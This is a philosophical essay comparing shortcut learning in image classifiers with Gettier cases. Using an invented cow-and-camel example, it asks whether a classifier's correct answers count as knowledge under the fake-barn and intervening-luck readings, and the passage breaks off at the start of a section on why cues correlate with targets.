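# Shortcut Learning and Knowledge: Fake Barns, Gettier Luck and Missing Justification

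## Shortcut classifiers, knowledge and two kinds of luck

Shortcut learning is a common failing of machine-learning systems. A system learns to give right answers by using a feature that usually accompanies the thing its makers care about, and it goes wrong when the feature appears without that thing. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gathered many scattered examples under that name. One is a network that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied its data and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on that hospital's scans, and its predictions largely relied on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

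Most research on the subject is about how to prevent such failures. But when a system gets the right answer by a shortcut, does the answer amount to knowledge? Philosophers have described many cases in which somebody believes a truth on good grounds but does not know it, because the belief is true by luck. Two of those cases, one about a sheep and one about a barn, look much like what a shortcut does, but they differ in an important respect, the kind of luck involved.

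### How a cue passes the test

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers give a learning algorithm many examples labeled with the correct category, and the algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs mostly match the labels. The result is a decision rule, a function from inputs to categories. The *target* is what the developers want the classifier to detect, such as a cow or a disease.

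To check whether the rule works, developers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This catches a classifier that has only memorised its examples, since it will do badly on new images. But the random split also guarantees that the test images resemble the training images in every systematic respect, because both come from the same mix of cases, the *home distribution*. Geirhos and colleagues note that a high score on such a test requires only a rule that is roughly right in the region of possible inputs where most of the probability lies. How the rule handles rare inputs has little effect on the score.

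To demonstrate this gap, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars). Test pictures from the same source have the same arrangement, so all three rules pass, and the score doesn't show which one the network learned. The network had learned to go by position, and its accuracy fell to chance on new pictures in which position no longer matched shape.

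Position is a *cue* here, meaning a feature of the input that goes with the target in some data but is not the target. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a cue, so it works on data like the training data but fails where the cue no longer goes with the target. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut only by its performance, as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks and fails under harder conditions. The definition used here includes the cue because relying on it explains the failure. They also admit that which rule counts as the intended one depends on the beholder. The intended rule is obvious for stars and moons, but for complex problems people mostly cannot write it down, which is why they turn to machine learning.

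Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues recount a story about rats that seemed to have learned to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour. This was surprising because rats barely see colour, and it turned out that they were using the smell of the paint.

The stock example in this literature is the cow. Networks that recognise cows on pasture fail on cows at the beach, because much of what they had learned was grass. A simplified version with invented figures is easier to reason about. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of cows and camels by one rule: if there is grass, it outputs "cow", and if there is sand, it outputs "camel". The home distribution contains as many cows as camels; 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A thousand photographs then divide like this:

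| | On grass (output "cow") | On sand (output "camel") |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 475 | 25 |
| Camels | 25 | 475 |

The classifier is right about 950 of the thousand, or 95%. The figure is the same if one looks only at the photographs it labels "cow", of which 475 in 500 do show cows. All its errors are *conflict cases*, inputs in which cue and target disagree, and it gets every conflict case wrong. (Real networks rarely lean on a single cue so purely; experiments on what they do respond to are a subject of their own.)

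The 95% accuracy will continue to hold on new photographs from the same source. It fails under *distribution shift*, a difference between the home distribution and the mix of cases the classifier is used on. At a zoo that keeps its camels on lawns, the classifier will label every camel a cow. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, start from this pattern of impressive accuracy under training conditions followed by failure in real settings.

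The classifier's failures are easy to fault, but it is harder to say what, if anything, is wrong with the 475 correct outputs, such as "cow" for a photograph of a cow on grass.

### Justified true belief

A true belief is not necessarily knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes a card player who is asked to name the top card of a shuffled deck. He picks the jack of hearts because he is fond of jacks, and happens to be right. To exclude such guesses, philosophers long required justification as well. On this account, a person knows something exactly when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* stresses that this is more a template than a finished theory, because it leaves open what justification consists in, though philosophers usually took it to be good evidence.

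Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, refuted this definition and similar ones from Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer. In the first of his two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the person who will get the job has ten coins in their pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he does not know it. His belief is true and he had good reason for it, yet hardly anyone would say that he knew. Other cases can be constructed the same way because ordinary justification is fallible. A person can have good reason for a belief that would have been false, except that something unrelated to that reason makes it true. Philosophers still do not agree on how to repair the definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia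 of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* reports that no analysis has won wide acceptance.

The most natural account of justification for classifiers is *reliabilism*, put forward by Alvin Goldman in 1979, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. The believer need not be able to cite evidence or explain the process. Vandenburgh (2023) points out in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that this fits machine learning well, because for someone who relies on a classifier's outputs, the probability of forming a true belief is the classifier's accuracy over the relevant situations. Defenders of reliabilism about computer models add that the accuracy has to hold where people actually use the model, where it often drops below the test score. The cow classifier keeps its 95% accuracy in its home setting. If that suffices for justification,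 which one may well deny, then the output "cow" meets every condition of the old definition of knowledge, and its defect must be the kind that Gettier found.

### The hidden sheep and the real barn

A farmer looks into a field, close up and in good light, sees what he takes to be a sheep, and so believes that there is a sheep in the field. He is actually looking at a large hairy dog with the shape of a sheep, but there is a sheep in the field, hidden behind the dog. The case goes back to Chisholm, who put the sheep behind a hill. This version comes from *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem* (Pritchard, 2015).

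The farmer's belief is true, and his eyesight gave him good grounds for it. But the sheep that makes the belief true played no part in why he believed it. If the sheep had wandered off during the night, he would have seen the same dog and believed the same thing.

The barn case has a different structure. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) imagined a man called Henry who is driving through the country and identifies a barn. Henry has excellent eyesight, the barn is in full view, and he has time to look properly. On these facts, almost anyone would grant that he knows it is a barn. Goldman then adds that the district Henry has just entered is full of papier-mâché façades, which travellers on the road invariably take for barns. Henry has not come across any of them yet, and he is looking at a real barn. In the version that Kelp (2011) discusses in *In Defence of Virtue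 Epistemology*, it is the only real barn in a field of façades.

Goldman thought that once we are told about the façades, we are strongly inclined to take back the claim that Henry knows. Most epistemologists have agreed, but some, including Ernest Sosa, hold that Henry does know, and some do not count the barn case as a true Gettier case.

Goldman saw that the change of verdict was hard to explain. Henry's evidence and the truth of his belief are the same with or without façades in the district, so the justified-true-belief account implies the same verdict in both cases. Goldman's own earlier theory, which required that the fact cause the belief, could not explain the change either, because the barn does cause Henry's belief, by the normal route of light and eyes. He then proposed that perceptual knowledge requires discrimination. To know that the thing is a barn, Henry must be able to tell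 the actual situation from any relevant situation in which it is not one. The possibility that he is looking at a fake exists in any countryside, but the façades make it relevant, and he cannot rule it out from the road.

This is more demanding than the reliabilism of 1979, because a process can yield mostly true beliefs overall, as Henry's eyes do, and still fail to distinguish barns from façades in one district.

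### Luck, safety and sensitivity

The farmer and Henry are both lucky to be right. Epistemologists call this *veritic luck*, which means that a belief is true by luck, given how the believer formed it. This excludes luck in getting the evidence, which doesn't prevent knowledge. Suppose a bank teller glances up at the one moment when a robber's mask slips and sees that the robber is the bank's president. She is lucky to have that evidence, but given the evidence, it is no accident that her belief is true, and she knows who robbed the bank.

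Pritchard builds on a general theory of luck that is modal, meaning that it considers what could have happened as well as what did. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and it is close if little would have to change in the actual world to reach it. On this account, an event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in a wide class of close worlds where the relevant starting conditions are the same.

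Luck in this sense depends on how easily things could have gone differently, not on how probable they were. Pritchard compares a losing lottery ticket with a losing bet, at about the same odds, that he will win gold in the 100 metres at the next Olympics. The ticket could easily have won, because only a few coloured balls had to fall a little differently, whereas a great deal about the world would have had to change for the bet to win. So only the lottery loss involves bad luck. Luck also comes in degrees, so someone whom a sniper's bullet misses by inches is luckier than someone whom it misses by a yard.

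So we cannot tell from the cow classifier's 95% accuracy whether a given right answer was lucky. We would need to know how close the conflict cases are, and a rare case can still be close.

Pritchard uses this account of luck to judge two conditions that philosophers had already proposed for excluding it. *Safety* requires that a belief formed on the same basis could not easily have been false. *Sensitivity* requires that the person would not have held the belief, on the same basis, if it had been false.

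The farmer's belief is unsafe because the hidden sheep could easily have strayed out of the field, and he would then have had the same view but a false belief. It is also insensitive because, in the nearest world without a sheep in the field, the dog is still in front of him and he still believes there is a sheep.

Henry's belief is also unsafe, because the same kind of glance a little further along the road would have made him take a façade for a barn. Whether the belief is also insensitive depends on what would have stood on that spot if no barn had. Goldman stipulates that if it were a façade, Henry would have mistaken it for a barn. If it were an empty field, he would not have believed he saw a barn. In a district so full of façades, it seems fair to treat a façade as the nearest substitute, which makes the belief insensitive, but the story does not strictly require this.

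The two tests agree so far, but they differ over remote possibilities. Safety depends only on worlds close to the actual one, while sensitivity depends on the nearest world in which the belief is false, however distant that is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Jonathan Vogel's example of a golf tournament in which 72 players face a tricky par three. Before the first round, one surely knows that they will not all make a hole-in-one. But if they were all going to, one would still believe that they would not, so the belief is insensitive even though it looks like knowledge. The belief is also safe, since such an outcome could not easily happen. This is one reason Pritchard prefers safety.

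Pritchard adds two refinements to his safety condition, and both bear on classifiers. First, the condition tolerates no error in the closest possible worlds and gradually more in worlds further away, so an error counts for more the more easily it could have happened. Second, it counts any false belief that the same basis would produce in nearby worlds, including beliefs in other propositions. For example, somebody who tosses a coin to settle a question in mathematics, and gets it right, has a belief that could not have been false, because a mathematical truth holds in every possible world. The belief is still risky, because the same coin could easily have led to false beliefs in other propositions. Likewise, a classifier's errors on other photographs can make its right answer to this one unsafe.

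### Two gusts of wind and a forcefield

Safety does not distinguish the sheep case from the barn case, since both beliefs are unsafe. Pritchard also thinks that knowledge requires more than safety. He imagines a helpful demon who, whenever a certain person forms a belief on some subject, changes the facts to fit it. The person's beliefs on that subject are perfectly safe because they cannot turn out false. But they do not seem to be knowledge, because the person's own abilities play no part in making them true. Pritchard therefore adds an *ability condition*, which requires that the belief be true because of the believer's own competence.

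The two cases differ in competence. Pritchard illustrates this with Archie, a skilled archer whose story Kelp sets out. Archie shoots well and his arrow hits the middle of the target. Luck can enter this story in two ways.

In one, a freak gust of wind blows the arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. Archie shot with skill, but the arrow hit because the second gust happened to correct for the first, not because of his skill.

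In the other case, there is no wind. Archie picked a target at random, unaware that every other target on the range had a forcefield that would have repelled his arrow. He was lucky in his choice and could easily have failed, but the arrow flew straight to the target and hit it because he shot well. Pritchard counts this hit as Archie's achievement, but not the hit in the case with the gusts.

These are the two kinds of veritic luck. In *intervening luck*, the link between method and truth breaks, but a coincidence makes the belief true anyway. In *environmental luck*, the method succeeds normally but could easily have failed in these surroundings. The farmer has intervening luck because the dog leads his belief astray, like the first gust, and the hidden sheep makes it true, like the second. Henry has environmental luck because he sees the barn as well as anyone ever sees one, and the façades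 around him don't interfere, like the targets with forcefields.

Pritchard thinks that both kinds of luck rule out knowledge. He grants that the intuition is weaker for Henry, and explains this by saying that Henry's ability contributes far more to his reaching the truth than the farmer's does. So it matters which case a shortcut resembles. If its right answers are like Henry's, they come from a competence and the fault lies in the surroundings, whereas competence does not explain why answers like the farmer's are right.

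### The classifier beside the farmer and Henry

The farmer and Henry are people with beliefs. To compare a classifier with them, we have to assume that its output can be assessed as a belief. On that assumption, the output "cow" stands for the belief that the photograph shows a cow, and the decision rule is the basis of that belief. This assumption is disputed. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists and found disagreement over when, if ever, a language model knows something. Vandenburgh avoids the problem by assessing the belief of a user who trusts the output.

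The comparison only needs to assume an output that is true or false and a process that produced it, not an inner life. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) takes this approach to language models. It counts correct actions that come with incorrect explanations as a case of epistemic luck, and it borrows Sosa's distinction between accurate performance, which achieves its aim, and apt performance, which achieves it through competence.

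When the classifier outputs "cow" for one of the 475 photographs of a cow standing on grass, its situation is in some ways Henry's. Nothing freakish has happened in the photograph, and the rule has worked as it does in 95% of its cases. The risk of error comes from other photographs, those of camels on grass, which the classifier could have been given and would have labelled "cow", much as Henry would have taken a façade for a barn.

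But Henry was looking at the barn, whereas the classifier's rule responds to the grass and would still output "cow" if the cow were removed from the pasture. In this respect the cow is like the sheep behind the dog. Unlike the sheep's position, though, the cow's position on grass is no fluke, since 95% of the cows in the home distribution stand on grass.

Vandenburgh has written more directly on this comparison than anyone else, and he uses both kinds of case. He likens a Covid detector that relied on the space above patients' shoulders to a man who reads the right time off a stopped clock, which is a Gettier case like the farmer's. He compares classifiers under distribution shift to Henry among the barn façades. The cow classifier relies on a cue and is also vulnerable to shift, so its right answer could be lucky in Henry's way or in the farmer's.

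## The fake-barn reading: right answers in surroundings full of traps

On the fake-barn reading, a shortcut classifier's right answers have the same fault as Henry's belief about the barn. The classifier works normally and its answer is true, but the answer could easily have been wrong because of the other cases around it. Vandenburgh has published this argument for classifiers under distribution shift. This report extends it to the cow classifier, using what Goldman and Pritchard wrote about people.

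### One photograph in two places

Suppose the classifier receives a photograph of a cow on grass from its home distribution and outputs "cow". Somebody then runs the same photograph through the same classifier at a zoo that keeps its camels on lawns. The classifier goes through the same steps and is right again. Only the other photographs it might have received are different. Few of them show a camel on grass at home, but many do at the zoo, and the classifier would label every one of those "cow".

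Goldman built his example in the same way. Only the district changes, so the district must be what keeps Henry from knowing that he sees a barn. Anyone who accepts this about Henry has a reason to accept it about the photograph. *Knowledge, Justification, and Adequate Reasons* (2014), a formal treatment of such cases, puts the point in terms of reasons. The driver's reason for believing in the barn is true in both counties, but it is adequate only in the county without façades.

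Nothing goes wrong in producing the answer, which also supports this reading. In the photograph, what looks like grass is grass, the rule works as it always does, and the animal is a cow. The answer needs no coincidence to make it right, unlike the farmer's, which was right only because of the hidden sheep. Van Riel (2016), in *Real Knowledge Undermining Luck*, describes the causal chain in a barn case as "perfect, unlike the environment".

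The fake-barn reading also fits the remedy, which is to change the surroundings. If somebody knocked down the façades, Henry could look at the same barn and know what it was. If the zoo moved its camels onto sand, the answer "cow" would be as good there as it was at home. But removing sheep-like dogs from the neighbourhood would not help the farmer, who has already formed his belief by looking at one. Machine learning researchers also tend to describe shortcuts as a mismatch between a rule and its surroundings. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2025) lists the grass rule as a failure under distribution shift, along with cases such as changed lighting and deliberately altered images.

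### What the mix of animals does

How risky the answer is depends on how many camels stand on grass. Since the classifier outputs "cow" whenever there is grass, the share of its "cow" answers that are right is the number of cows on grass divided by the number of all animals on grass. Here are three mixes of a thousand photographs, each with 500 cows and 500 camels:

| Where the animals stand | Cows on grass | Camels on grass | "Cow" is right |
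|---|---|---|---|
| Home: 95% of cows and 5% of camels on grass | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| Half of the cows and half of the camels on grass | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| 20% of cows and 80% of camels on grass | 100 | 400 | 20% |

In the second mix, grass carries no information about the animal, so the classifier is no more accurate than a coin toss. In the third, grass is evidence that the animal is not a cow, and someone who always believed the opposite of the output would be right 80% of the time. Yet the classifier still answers correctly for each of the hundred cows on grass in that mix, by the same steps it uses in its original setting. Those hundred photographs correspond to the real barn that Henry sees.

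The label "cow" can become unreliable even if the animals stand where they usually do. Suppose that 95% of cows still stand on grass and 95% of camels on sand, but a collection of 2,000 photographs has only 100 cows and 1,900 camels. Then 95 cows and 95 camels stand on grass, so a classifier that labels every animal on grass "cow" is right about half of them. Its accuracy over the whole collection is still 95%, mostly because it is right about the 1,805 camels on sand.

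So overall accuracy can hide the problem, because it is as high as ever even though a "cow" answer is now no more reliable than a coin toss. The fake-barn argument therefore depends on the error rate among answers of the kind in question, here the "cow" answers.

### Which errors count

Even among answers of the same kind, not every possible error threatens knowledge. Goldman imagines Oscar, who sees a dachshund in an open field and correctly believes that it is a dog. Wolves frequent the field, and Oscar would mistake one for a dog because he confuses wolves with German shepherds. It would be absurd to conclude that Oscar doesn't know the dachshund is a dog, even though there is a relevant possibility in which the animal is not a dog and he still believes that it is.

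Goldman's explanation is that a wolf would have produced the belief through a different appearance. Oscar recognises a dachshund by its long body, small size and droopy ears, and a wolf has none of these. A possible error disqualifies a belief only if it is relevant, as the façades are in Henry's district, and is also what Goldman calls a perceptual equivalent of the actual situation. A perceptual equivalent would give the believer an experience that matches the actual one in every respect that is causally relevant to the belief.

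For the cow classifier, a camel on grass is an equivalent of a cow on grass, because the hump is in the pixels but has no effect on the output. Goldman has a human parallel in Sam, who cannot tell Judy from her twin Trudy. The twins have different eyebrows, and Sam's visual experience registers the difference, but he has never learned to associate Judy with eyebrows of a particular shape, so Trudy is still an equivalent of Judy for him. The classifier relies on grass, so it will mistake any animal on a lawn for a cow, whereas Henry's façades had to be very cleverly made to fool travellers.

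The dachshund example matters more when a classifier can reach the same answer in several ways. Suppose a network outputs "cow" 500 times. In 300 cases it responds to a black-and-white hide and is always right. In the other 200 it responds to grass under something brown and is right 100 times; the errors are brown camels. Overall it is right 80% of the time, but that figure is too low for answers based on the hide and too high for answers based on grass. The camels have as little to do with the black-and-white cows as the wolf has with the dachshund, so the errors about them do not threaten the answers based on the hide.

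An answer can also be very stable without being safe. Hornischer calls a model's behaviour robust on an input if the model behaves the same way on all relevantly similar inputs. If we count photographs of the same pasture with different animals as similar, the grass rule is robust, since it outputs "cow" for all of them. Safety requires the answer to be true in the nearby cases, and the rule is unsafe because it still outputs "cow" when the animal is not a cow.

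### The detector that mistakes SARS for Covid

Vandenburgh's example is a detector that reliably tells Covid patients from healthy people but also labels SARS, an earlier and related infection, as Covid. Where SARS is rare, the detector may be both reliable and safe. Vandenburgh argues that in a hospital where SARS is fairly common, all its Covid diagnoses are unsafe, including the correct ones, because the patient could easily have been one with SARS instead, and the detector would have given the same output.

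To explain why the other patients should affect the diagnosis of this one, Vandenburgh suggests treating the patient as a random draw from the local population. He finds it plausible to count the SARS case as a nearby possibility if, given that the detector outputs "Covid", the probability that a patient drawn this way has SARS is above some threshold.

He gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the detector flags every patient who has Covid or SARS and nobody else. In a hospital with 500 Covid patients for each SARS patient, a flagged patient has a 1 in 501 chance of having SARS, or about 0.2%. In a hospital with two Covid patients for each SARS patient, the chance is 1 in 3. If the threshold for safety lies between those two figures, a correct diagnosis is safe in the first hospital and unsafe in the second, even if the scans are identical.

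Vandenburgh compares the hospital with the district of barn façades, where Goldman's driver lacks knowledge even though he believes the right thing for the right reason. He says such surroundings are rare for human perception but a serious concern for machine learning. They might become more common for people too. If enough photographs on a social media site are fake, someone who sees a real one there does not know it is real without further evidence.

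Vandenburgh treats deliberate deception in the same way. An attacker can change the output of some image classifiers by altering a single pixel. But people can also be deceived, for instance by a mule painted to look like a zebra, and visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that they see zebras. For him, the importance of such attacks depends on whether they are likely where the model is used.

An earlier paper, *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019), also applied Goldman's fake-barn case to machines. It turned the case into an experiment on systems that learn to make predictions, to examine whether reliability could be enough for knowledge without any other justification.

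The doctor may have information that the detector lacks. Van Riel imagines a driver in the district of façades whose partner has told him that there is either a barn or a church at a certain crossing. At the crossing, he sees the barn. Van Riel thinks the driver knows it is a barn, even if he relies only on what he sees, because he has information that rules out a façade. A doctor who already knew that a patient did not have SARS would be in a similar position. Van Riel concludes that we should judge luck relative to everything that supports a person's belief, not only the method that produced it.

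The SARS detector matches Henry's case well, but it is not a plain case of a shortcut. Vandenburgh does not specify which features it uses. Presumably it responds to signs of disease in the lungs, since it distinguishes both infections from health but not from each other. Covid causes such signs, and SARS causes similar ones. Relying on them is quite different from relying on the space above a patient's shoulders.

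Vandenburgh extends the comparison with Henry to models that rely on background features, such as an animal's habitat or a hospital's procedures, and fail in a zoo or a new hospital. But he mainly discusses shortcuts separately, as right answers for the wrong reason. So the SARS example doesn't by itself show that a right answer based on grass has only the fault that Henry's belief has.

### One error in twenty

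According to the fake-barn reading, the cow classifier's correct answers would count as knowledge if the surroundings were not full of traps. Its correct answers must therefore count as knowledge in its home surroundings, where 5% of its "cow" answers are false. Whether they do depends on whether that error rate is low enough.

Whether an answer counts as safe depends on where we set the threshold for nearby errors. In *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, Vandenburgh writes π for the probability below which we may ignore a possible error that did not occur. He leaves open whether π is the same in all cases or varies with the context. If π is 1%, the answer "cow" is unsafe even at home, but if π is 10%, the answer passes this part of the test. The human counterpart would be a district with nineteen barns and one façade, where it is much less obvious that Henry fails to know.

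Pritchard would not decide the matter by a percentage, because he judges luck by how close an error is to what actually happened, not by how probable it is. It seems that nobody can know their lottery ticket has lost just by thinking about the odds. But they can know it from a reliable newspaper, even if the paper misprints results more often than a ticket wins. Philosophers have objected that the safety condition cannot support both conclusions, because it has to be strict about lotteries and lenient about ordinary evidence. Pritchard replies that safety is strictest about the closest errors, and that a lottery win is as close as an error can be.

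Whether the classifier's answer is more like the lottery belief or the newspaper belief depends on where the photographs come from. If they are drawn at random from one large pool, a different draw could have produced a camel on grass, just as a different draw could have produced a lottery win, and the camel was far more likely. The answer is then unsafe even in the classifier's home setting. If this batch instead comes from a dairy farm that has never had a camel, the answer looks safe. The pool as a whole still contains one camel for every nineteen cows on grass, but a camel in that pasture is a remote possibility.

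Vandenburgh's treatment of shortcuts is stricter. He discusses models that tell gulls from warblers by whether there is water in the background. The test is to keep the water and replace the gull with a warbler. If the model still outputs "gull", Vandenburgh counts its original answer as unsafe, even if the model is very reliable in the real world. By this test the answer "cow" is unsafe at home, however few camels stand on grass. The SARS patient, by contrast, was a nearby possibility only where SARS was common. The two verdicts use different measures of how near a possibility is. The fake-barn reading needs the measure from the SARS case, because under the replacement test the answer was already unsafe before the zoo, so the zoo cannot make it unsafe.

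Goldman doubted that there is always a definite answer about which possibilities are relevant. He asked whether façades would be a relevant possibility if there were none in Henry's district but some in Sweden, or if Sweden had once had a single façade that is now gone. He thought that people are more apt to take an alternative seriously the more likely it is and the more it resembles the actual situation, but he was inclined to think that the meaning of "know" sets no exact boundary. The home mix may therefore be a borderline case. The comparison with Henry is much more convincing for the mix in which "cow" is right one time in five, which is not borderline.

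### Good at home, bad elsewhere

Henry's way of recognising barns works almost everywhere and fails in one odd district, whereas a shortcut works on cases like the training data and often fails elsewhere. In Goldman's story, Henry's eyesight is generally reliable, but a network can classify every training picture correctly without being reliable in general.

This matters because the problem with a shortcut may well be that the method as a whole is unreliable, which Vandenburgh says is not the problem in cases like Henry's.

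The analogy still holds despite this reversal. For example, a forager might learn to recognise an edible mushroom in the woods where she grew up, then move to a country where a poisonous species looks exactly the same. If the first mushroom she picks there happens to be the edible one, her belief that it is edible seems lucky in the same way as Henry's belief. But most people would say that she knew her mushrooms were edible back home, where the poisonous species does not grow. Like a shortcut, her method works reliably only in some surroundings, but it can apparently still give her knowledge there.

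It is also not just an accident that the grass rule works at home. Goldman adds a condition on how a person acquired their way of forming beliefs. In his example, Sam falls, hits his head and from then on identifies a woman as Judy only if she has a mole over her left eye. By chance, Judy develops such a mole that day. Sam can now tell Judy from her twin, but Goldman doubts that Sam knows it is Judy when he sees her, because he acquired the ability by accident. Goldman tentatively suggests that the ability should come from experience with the objects concerned. A classifier that has learned from thousands of photographs of cows has at least something like that experience.

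The reversal does change which situations we can compare. In his paper on causal safety, Vandenburgh observes that something that looks like a barn is unlikely to be a façade worldwide but likely to be one in Henry's district. He prefers the local probability because it matches what people would find by sampling their own surroundings. The grass rule's chance of error is low at home and may be high worldwide. If we use the worldwide figures, Henry passes the test and the classifier fails it even at home. If we use the local ones, Henry fails, and the classifier may pass at home and fail at the zoo. Either way, Henry among the façades corresponds to the classifier away from home.

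Even among the façades, Henry keeps an ability that the classifier loses. He cannot tell a barn from a fake, but he can still tell a barn from a silo, a tractor or an empty field. In the mix where half the cows and half the camels stand on grass, the grass rule does no better than chance at telling them apart. If Pritchard is right that people are tempted to say Henry knows because of his ability, there is no similar temptation to say that the classifier knows.

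### Seeing the barn and responding to the grass

A larger difference is that Henry is looking at the barn, while the grass alone determines the classifier's output. Millar, in *The Scope of Perceptual Knowledge*, holds that in the primary sense of perceptual knowledge, one perceives that a thing is of a certain kind only if one perceives the thing. He contrasts this with a looser sense, due to Fred Dretske, in which a traffic officer sees that a driver was speeding by seeing the length of the tyre marks. *Knowing What Things Look Like* quotes a similar contrast from J. L. Austin. Pig-like marks and buckets of pig food are evidence that an animal is a pig, but once the animal is in plain view, one can just see that it is. The classifier relies on the grass as indirect evidence of this kind, even though the object to be classified is also in the image.

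A defender of the fake-barn reading can reply that Henry also has only a cue. From the road he sees the front of a building, but not the back walls and interior it needs to be a barn. A front like that usually belongs to a barn in ordinary country but not among the façades, much as grass and cows usually appear together in pastures but not at the zoo.

Goldman's theory supports this reply up to a point. In a note, he says he thinks the features that cause a perception need not guarantee that the belief is true. Light reaches us only from a dog's surface, and something other than a dog could have the same surface on the side we see. He requires only that no such thing be a relevant possibility. By that standard, a barn front is good evidence wherever there are no façades, and the defender can argue that grass is equally good evidence wherever camels stay on sand.

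The front Henry sees is part of the barn, whereas the grass is not part of the cow. When Henry sees the front, the barn causes his experience, and his belief is about the barn. Goldman's analysis requires this match, since he assumes that a perceptual belief concerns the object that causes the experience behind it. With the grass rule, the pasture causes the output, but the output is supposed to be about the cow. So even Goldman's account, which places few requirements on surface features, would not count this as perceptual knowledge of the cow, whether or not there are camels nearby. One might still infer "cow" from the grass, but Goldman sets inference aside.

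The feature a rule uses probably doesn't have to be part of the object. A cow's shadow is not part of the cow, but a rule that recognised cows by their shadows would still respond to something the cow produces. The front of a barn also depends on the barn and would disappear with it, whereas the grass would still be there if the cow were led away.

Goldman also asks why we are tempted to say that an automatic door "knows" somebody is coming. He explains that the door has a mechanism that changes its internal state when an object is in front of it, so it can tell something from nothing. The grass rule cannot tell even whether an animal is present. It separates pastures from deserts, but in any one pasture its output is the same with a cow, a camel or no animal.

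The SARS detector does not have this defect if it responds to damage that Covid has done to the lungs. Its right answers then depend on the disease that makes them true, and the danger of error comes from the many SARS patients around, as it comes from the façades in Henry's case. The many camels at the zoo likewise explain why the classifier that uses the grass rule is so often wrong there. But even if we removed every camel, the cow would still play no part in producing the answer "cow". Vandenburgh's separate argument about statistical evidence starts from this gap.

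## The intervening-luck reading and luck built into the method

A cow on grass makes the classifier's answer true without helping to produce it, just as the hidden sheep does with the farmer's belief. On the intervening-luck reading, the classifier's correct answers are lucky in the same way as the farmer's belief, and would be even if no camel ever stood on grass.

In *The Gettier Problem*, Church describes this kind of luck as a belief being true for reasons that the believer's own reasons do not capture. In Gettier's first case, the job applicant Smith had reasons that concerned only his rival, but facts about Smith himself made his belief true. The classifier seems to be in Smith's position, since its only reason for answering "cow" is the grass, and the grass is not what makes that answer true.

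### A clock that stopped at 8:14

Vandenburgh compares shortcuts to Bertrand Russell's stopped clock. Someone sees a clock that shows 8:14 and believes it is 8:14. Clocks are good evidence of the time, and it is 8:14, but this clock has stopped and would have shown 8:14 at any other time. *A Theory of Machine Learning* (2024) also uses a clock that is right by luck to argue that a machine that happens to compute a true probability has not thereby learned it.

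In any one pasture, the grass rule is like the stopped clock, because it outputs "cow" whatever animal walks in, just as the clock's hands stay at 8:14. The likeness is weaker over many photographs. A stopped clock is right for only two minutes a day, or about 0.14% of the time, so getting the right time from it is rare luck, whereas we should expect a right answer from the grass rule at home because it is right 95% of the time there.

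### Bad luck cancelled by good luck

In *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, Zagzebski (1994) gave a recipe for constructing Gettier cases. It starts with a belief that is justified enough for knowledge but false through bad luck. It then keeps the justification the same and adds good luck that makes the belief true after all. She argues that this works against any definition of knowledge on which justified beliefs are usually, but not always, true.

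In one of her examples, Dr Jones believes that her patient has virus X because he has all the symptoms and a very high level of antibodies. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies remain from an old infection. The diagnosis would be false, except that the patient has also just caught virus X, too recently for it to have caused any symptoms or changed his antibody level. So the diagnosis is true, but its truth has nothing to do with Dr Jones's evidence.

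Zagzebski wrote about people, but her recipe also works for the classifier. The classifier labels a photograph of a camel on grass "cow" because the grass misleads it. Adding a real cow far off in the background makes the label true, if the label means that the photograph shows a cow. The classifier is then right by luck, because of the distant cow, which plays the same role as the sheep behind the dog.

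Such photographs are rare. In an ordinary photograph of a cow on grass, nothing has gone wrong that good luck would have to correct. An example by Brian Skyrms, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference. A pyromaniac believes that his next match will light because matches of that brand have always lit. Impurities would have kept this match from lighting, but a rare burst of radiation ignites it just as he strikes it. He seems not to know that it will light. If he had picked a normal match from the same box, most people would say that he knew, even though he had the same evidence. The cow on grass is like the normal match, because the regularity that the classifier relies on has held.

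Another difficulty is that the grass rule's errors come from a fixed limitation of the rule, not from bad luck in Zagzebski's sense. She says that in her cases the falsity of the original belief does not come from any "systematically describable element in the situation". If it did, philosophers could add the absence of that element to the definition of knowledge, and the definition would then guarantee truth. But the grass rule's errors are easy to describe. They are all conflict cases, and if we excluded those, the rule would never be wrong.

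This may not be decisive, because philosophers dispute what the recipe covers. Zagzebski applies it to the fake barns, in a version with three façades for each real barn. It is bad luck that the driver's normally reliable eyesight is unreliable there, and good luck that he is looking at a real barn. Church and Pritchard treat this as a different kind of luck, so fitting her recipe would not by itself show that a shortcut is like the farmer's case rather than Henry's. *Gettier Cases and Gettier-Style Epistemic Luck* (2015) argues that the recipe is neither necessary nor sufficient for constructing Gettier cases.

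With or without the recipe, whether a right answer is a coincidence depends on why the cue goes with the target.

### Why the cue goes with the target

A cue may correlate with the target by chance, because of how somebody collected the data, or because of a stable cause. Neither Zagzebski nor Vandenburgh divides shortcuts this way, but the division matters here.

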